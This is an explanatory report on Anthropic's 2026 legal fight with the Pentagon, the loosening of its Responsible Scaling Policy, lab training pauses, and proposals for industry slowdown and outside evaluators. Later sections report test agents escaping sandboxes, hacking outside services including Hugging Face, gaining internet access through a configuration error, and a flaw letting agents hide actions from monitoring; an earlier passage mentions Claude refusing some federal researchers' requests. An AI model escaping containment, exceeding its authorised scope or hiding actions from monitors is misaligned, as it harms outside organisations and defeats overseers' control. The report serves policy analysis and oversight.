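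The company's other main option was to sue, which it did on 9 March in two courts. It needed two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the Pentagon's use of Section 3252 and to the two social media orders went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

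Anthropic had many allies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) brought together free-speech groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association that had opposed SB 53 when Anthropic endorsed it. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later took Anthropic's side. This support made it harder to portray the company as an enemy of the military, but there is no sign that it changed Hegseth's mind.

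By arguing in public, Anthropic probably made the government's retaliation more severe, but it also gained its strongest argument in court. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons not to trust it. Lin treated the same phrase as evidence that the government was punishing speech.

### How OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position

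Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic asked the court to block the Pentagon from steering work to OpenAI and other rivals on the basis of the designation.

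An example with invented numbers shows why a willing rival matters so much. Suppose the Pentagon loses 10 units of value for each month it lacks a replacement for Claude, and would lose 100 units by accepting Anthropic's two limits, mostly because other suppliers would then ask for limits of their own. Refusing is then the better choice if a replacement takes less than ten months. If a rival can take over in six months, the Pentagon loses only 60 units by refusing, so it should refuse. If every capable lab insists on the same limits and the Pentagon needs two years to develop a substitute, refusing loses it 240 units, and it would lose less by accepting the limits.

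OpenAI's agreement therefore reduced Anthropic's power even though it changed nothing about Claude. It made it credible that the Pentagon would leave Anthropic, much as Microsoft's job offers in 2023 had made it credible that OpenAI's staff would leave. A joint refusal by the labs might have produced a different result, but each lab could gain a large customer by not taking part, and an explicit agreement among competitors on sales terms could have created antitrust problems. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies supported Anthropic by telling Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI, but they had no say over whether their employers sold to the Pentagon.

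### Two courts and two statutes

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the social media posts. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. The ruling was quick for a court, but by then agencies had been dropping Claude for almost a month, and some had blocked it within hours of Trump's post.

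On 8 April a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, made under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel's reference to "an active military conflict". Lin's injunction didn't cover this designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its own contracts.

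On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had applied Section 3252 far beyond its purpose. Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael had done it instead, while negotiating the contract. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, but the government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The government's remaining concern was that the company might tamper with a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

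Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its decision depended heavily on a difference in wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, concluded that the act doesn't require a hostile motive. They agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

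The two courts also disagreed about the significance of two incidents: Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a federal health agency, and an Anthropic executive had raised a question about Claude's use in a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court majority thought these incidents made it reasonable to fear that Claude might not cooperate during combat. Lin had noted that the health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 act did require malicious intent. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed her, so party alone doesn't explain the split.

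The rulings left contractors in an awkward position. The Pentagon can order them to remove Claude from work they do for it, but Lin's injunction still stops it from banning their other business with Anthropic. The injunction also stops civilian agencies from dropping Claude just because Trump told them to, though they may choose another product for ordinary reasons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create these risks. It is also unclear how many contracts the Pentagon has ended. The April panel wrote that the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but the government later argued in San Francisco that Anthropic hadn't yet lost its federal contracts.

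On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question.

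Two days later, the request was still undecided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is a reason to take the request seriously, but full appeals courts rehear very few cases, so a forecaster would also want to know how many similar requests the court had turned down.

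### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters choose a president to command the armed forces, and that Congress and the courts decide what those forces may lawfully do. In its view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part in military decisions without answering to voters. Hegseth contrasted the commander-in-chief and the American people with "unelected tech executives". The government's practical argument is that a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty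 created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It argued that a supplier may still decide what it sells and on what terms, especially when it knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. An arms maker that knows a missile fails in cold weather, for example, should be able to refuse to sell it for use in the Arctic. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a use can be lawful and still damage democracy because legislators never imagined what AI would make possible. A customer who disagrees can buy elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do so.

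Each side's case is strongest on points that the other largely concedes. Anthropic didn't claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and Thayer, at least, doesn't claim that the Pentagon may force a company to sell. The two sides disagree more sharply about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Someone who believes that elected officials should have the last word on military AI could still think it wrong to threaten a company's business with unrelated customers, and an admirer of Anthropic's limits could accept that the Pentagon was entitled to remove Claude from its contractors' military work.

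### Who was likely to yield?

Suppose that on 25 February a researcher had estimated the chance that the Pentagon would accept both limits by the end of 2026. They might have put the chance that a rival would quickly agree to supply the Pentagon at 80%, and the chance that the Pentagon would accept the limits at 5% if one did and 40% if none did. The overall estimate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 12%. These numbers are invented with hindsight, but the facts behind them were available at the time. Hegseth had other vendors, and he would lose face by retreating because he had issued a general order and made a public demand.

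A separate estimate of Anthropic's chance of yielding would also have been low. The contract was worth relatively little to Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. The best reason for a higher estimate was that the two sides might find compromise wording that each could call a victory. Michael's email of 4 March shows that this was still a real possibility after the public break, but a researcher who relied on the angry posts would have missed it.

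None of these estimates depends on who was right. Amodei's belief that Claude was unfit for autonomous warfare made Anthropic less likely to yield, and would have done so even if it was mistaken. If Anthropic had instead refused, with equal conviction and the same rivals, to let the military use Claude on Sundays, almost everyone would have found its position less defensible. But a forecaster would have had little reason to change the odds of either side giving way.

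If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the exclusion, Anthropic will regain the right to compete for Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon won't have to award it one. A researcher might put the chance of a new contract by the end of 2027 at 25% if Anthropic wins and 15% if it loses. The difference is small because a court win would leave Hegseth's "any lawful use" order in place, and OpenAI would still be willing to sell.

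## Labs stopping their own work, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. By the end of September both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training anyway, apparently without any court or regulator telling them to. They did so largely because these pauses meant giving up much less than the promise required. The pauses covered only part of each lab's work and lasted days or weeks, whereas the promise had committed Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were adequate, whatever its rivals did.

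### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe or it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make sure that criminals would find it hard to steal and that even states would find it expensive to steal. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed.

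Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the level concerned. It would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore be tested again before it could become dangerous.

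If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether it was a false alarm. If the danger was real, Anthropic would resume training only when the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether to delete them.

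Anthropic's policy made no allowance for ordinary competition. In a footnote, the company rejected the idea that its models could be acceptable because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the rules. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

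In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

### Version 3.0 and the lead over competitors

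Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

An appendix about competitors still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor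 that has or will soon have such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months and needed five months to finish its safeguards, the 2023 policy would require it to wait the full five months. Version 3.0 would let it resume as soon as it considered its lead insignificant, perhaps after two months. As in the race model, the size of the lead limits how much safety work the leader does.

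The appendix requires no delay if a careless rival is level with Anthropic or ahead of it, which is also when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Both duties depend on good evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, so it is free to continue in doubtful cases.

Anthropic also reversed its position on comparing its models with other companies'. It may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must both approve, and Anthropic must report what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to seek regulation. The extra approvals make the argument harder to use casually, though the board is also responsible for a company that loses money and customers when it waits.

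Anthropic may still pause voluntarily in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, makes this clear, and said it had also been true of version 3.0. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Was the promise worth anything?

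Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful lab can no longer do safety research at the frontier. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

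In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company, because stopping the most capable state hackers would probably take help from national security agencies.

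Ambiguous tests are a reason to design better tests or to pause more readily, and don't by themselves justify dropping the promise. The impossibility of some safeguards is a better reason to drop it, since waiting for them could mean stopping forever. The argument about careless rivals is the most important, but it assumes that Anthropic is more careful than they are and that its stopping wouldn't influence them or their governments. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing both assumptions. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

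Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The 2023 policy did allow revisions, but its emergency exception was for imminent global catastrophe, a much narrower case than ordinary competition.

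A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, they had used the promise to answer criticism of Anthropic's part in the AI race, and the promise had helped the company before requiring it to give up much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

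In a second post, thezvi objects that the new policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. This is largely right. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a new release doesn't have to wait for the next one. The policy gives a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of approving relevant releases, but it doesn't specify what result would make that person refuse.

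Still, the old promise had some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build filters that block requests for help with weapons, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic also says the level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been ruinous. The record therefore shows that the promise could make Anthropic spend money on safeguards, but gives no evidence that it could have made Anthropic fall behind competitors.

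### The stops of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs in which a model could execute code.

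In August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it to favour whatever scored well. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release, while the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second trigger besides the July breach. Early evidence suggested that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

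OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had resumed some smaller training and evaluation work, partly to collect "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

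Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems. It disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

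On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. About a week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

| Lab | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | What the lab gave up |
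|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | July breach and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Earlier releases |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | July breach and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Progress on its most ambitious training |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Models entering outside systems during tests | Some training and test results |
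| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reaching the internet | Research on those models |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October date dropped | Model not reliably staying within its authorised scope | Sales of a new model |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause, but didn't disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still in force. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

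OpenAI has not quantified its losses, though it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The length of the pauses gives some idea of those losses. Eleven days is about a twentieth of the seven months by which Epoch estimates Chinese models have trailed American ones. OpenAI's American competitors were closer than that, but one of them was also pausing part of its work in August.

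### Why they stopped

The simplest explanation is that the labs stopped because of what they had learned about their models. OpenAI discovered that its agents could break into other companies, and Anthropic discovered comparable incidents only when it looked for them. Both then wanted to know what else their models could do. This explains the timing well. It also implies that a lab would pause for a long time, even under heavy competition, if it learned that a model seemed too dangerous to continue training. It doesn't fully explain why OpenAI resumed so quickly, because its tests during the September pause revealed more problems. Teams of agents that OpenAI set to attack its defences found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted within 11 days.

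Its need for security explains that speed better. A lab whose agents can get through its own defences has to worry about its trade secrets and model weights as well as strangers' computers. The stops also had the scope a security team would choose. OpenAI's focused on runs that could execute code or use tools, and Anthropic's on its riskier training environments. After the September pause, OpenAI barred its research environments from the internet. A security problem could justify a long pause if repairs took months, because a lab that leaks its weights also helps its competitors. But a security team would normally let each system restart as soon as it was repaired.

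Legal and reputational risk probably mattered too. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might complain to a regulator or sue. A company in that position would want to show that it had reacted promptly. This motive would also explain why it announced the pause sooner than the restart, though OpenAI may have waited until it had fixed the software flaws it was disclosing at the same time. Liability could sustain a long pause if the expected damages exceeded the profit from continuing. A large court award might be enough to do that, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small.

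Whatever the motive, short and partial pauses do a lab little harm. Suppose a lab loses 1 unit for each week it pauses, and another 50 if it pauses for more than ten weeks, because a rival then overtakes it. Without a pause, there is a 20% chance of another serious breach, in which the lab would lose 40 units. A two-week pause for repairs would cut that chance to 5%, and a six-month pause would cut it to 1%.

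| Choice | Cost of pausing | Expected cost of a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Two weeks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 76 | 0.4 | 76.4 |

The lab should pause for two weeks and no longer. The six-month pause would be the best choice only if a breach cost the lab more than 1,850 units, about 46 times the assumed amount. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the first repairs remove most of the risk and a long pause loses the lab its lead. The calculation also counts only the lab's own costs. If most of the harm from a breach falls on outsiders who can't win compensation in court, a pause that would be worthwhile for society may still look like a bad choice to the lab.

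The low cost of pausing therefore explains why the pauses were short. It is also the only one of the four explanations that predicts competing labs will not pause for long. Each of the other three could lead to a long pause, but only if the danger, the damages or the repairs were much greater than they seem to have been in 2026.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a costly stop. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, which a lab can't fix by blocking the model's internet access. OpenAI also gave up a product with a planned release date. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so its customers had less reason to leave than if it had held back its only competitive model.

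Anthropic paused some training within months of March 2026, though a forecaster reading version 3.0 that month could easily have concluded that it wouldn't pause any that year. The stops of 2026 are good evidence that labs will often pause. They provide very little evidence about whether a lab will keep pausing after a rival overtakes it, because no lab is known to have lost its position by waiting.

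### Who can order a stop

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that depend on it. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but that veto is weak if the chief executive can replace the officer. Since version 3.0, the Trust has gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but the policy doesn't let them halt a run.

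At OpenAI, management can pause training and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but outside evaluators can only look and report. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for danger, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

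*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general problem and argues that nothing connects the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Companies build systems and make the decisions about them, evaluators can check systems but not stop them, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Even inside a lab, someone with the authority to stop a system may not understand the danger in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

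They therefore want labs to answer publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title isn't enough;
- the date when the arrangement came or will come into force;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
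- a stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

The labs' publications meet part of this standard. Anthropic's policy is dated and describes who decides, but it identifies the Responsible Scaling Officer only by title. It requires quarterly updates to the board on reported violations but doesn't require Anthropic to publish how many there were. In the August and October statements quoted by news outlets, OpenAI gave the lengths of its pauses and the date it restarted, but it wrote "we" throughout and didn't say who ordered the pauses. Both labs can point to stops they have used, which they couldn't have done as convincingly a year earlier.

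Of the four requirements, outsiders could learn most from the count of decisions that changed after somebody objected. It would show whether objections have any effect, including in cases where nobody outside the lab ever hears of a problem. A count of stops means little alone, because a lab that stops often may have either vigilant staff or poor precautions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want labs to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These figures would measure how far checking lags behind building, as it did when more powerful models overtook Anthropic's laboratory trial before it could settle anything.

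Labs could publish all this without slowing down or revealing what their models can do, so they would lose little by doing it. For the same reason, publishing it wouldn't make a lab stop when it had a lot to lose by stopping. To make labs stop in such cases, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each lab, paid from a common fund, who can halt certain training runs and releases and whom the chief executive can't dismiss. They compare this with bank supervision, and point out that the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September would have access but no power to stop anything.

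Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may gain if labs take up their ideas. They acknowledge that a supervisor whose authority rests on a contract would be weak, because a lab told to abandon years of work could withdraw from the agreement, restructure, or move the work abroad. If a lab signed alone, its rivals could also carry on, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the supervisor's power to stop a lab should take effect only after a set number of labs have signed.

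## Labs and governments trying to slow down together, 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a statement about how hard it was for any company to slow down alone. By mid-September several of those companies' chief executives had publicly backed the idea of slowing down together. A joint slowdown needs labs that prefer it to racing, a way for each lab to check whether the others are complying, and usually some penalty for breaking it. By early December two labs had arranged for outsiders to check on them, but no labs had announced an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI.

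### The letter, the essay and the replies

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures. The signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down first. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace development "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller lab Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

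Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another signatory, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weak models of that time. He wrote that with the models of 2026, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

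Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow AI progress.

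Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Musk's proposal would be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has released a model. But it wouldn't address either of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, since AI speeds up AI research inside the lab and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

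President Trump refused to slow down, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### The White House accord

Three days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of control: monitoring what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

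Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method.

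That summary is fair, because a lab could keep all four promises while doubling its pace. But the accord committed Google, Meta and xAI to some outside evaluation, which Amodei and Altman couldn't have promised on their behalf. It also gave rivals a president-approved reason to meet. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, although their companies own many of the data centres where a slowdown would have to happen.

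### A game with two labs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause, with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
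|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing either way, and so does B, so both continue and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both paused. Trust wouldn't help, because a lab does better by continuing even when it is certain its rival will pause.

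A penalty can change this. Suppose a lab that breaks a joint pause has probability q of being caught, and loses L if it is. The average payoff from breaking the pause is then 4 − qL, so the pause is stable if qL is at least 1. The penalty has to be at least 2 if evaluators would catch half of all breaches, and at least 10, more than twice the highest payoff in the game, if they would catch only one in ten.

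The effect also depends on when the penalty applies. A law that punishes a lab for continuing, whatever its rival does, makes pausing the better choice in every case once qL exceeds 1. But if the penalty applies only to a lab that breaks a pause its rival is observing, two labs that both continue will still have no reason to stop.

Now suppose that racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, because a disaster would hurt the lab that caused it as well as everyone else. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, it expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from continuing. Pausing is at least as good once p reaches 0.5. No penalty is necessary in this version, but each lab needs some confidence that the other will pause, and much more confidence if there are more labs. If a pause works only when all four of a lab's rivals join, and they decide independently, the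 lab has to think each of them is at least 84% likely to join.

In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A lab that believed the first set of payoffs would have no reason to do either, so if Anthropic meant it, it must think that racing ahead alone is worse than a joint pause. Trump sees nearly the opposite game. "You're going to have a winner and a loser", he said at the signing, "and you're probably not going to have a second place." Someone who believes that will assign a very high payoff to continuing alone and a payoff of zero or less to pausing alone.

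Public statements also affect how likely each lab thinks the others are to pause. At the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still wanted development to slow down, and he may doubt that enough developers would join a pause. Even so, rivals that were relying on Anthropic's June statement now have less reason to do so.

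### Who could check

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR seems to have got better terms than Anthropic first offered.

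Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the consultancy Accenture and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord was easier for OpenAI to fulfil than the pledge Altman had made 17 days before the accord.

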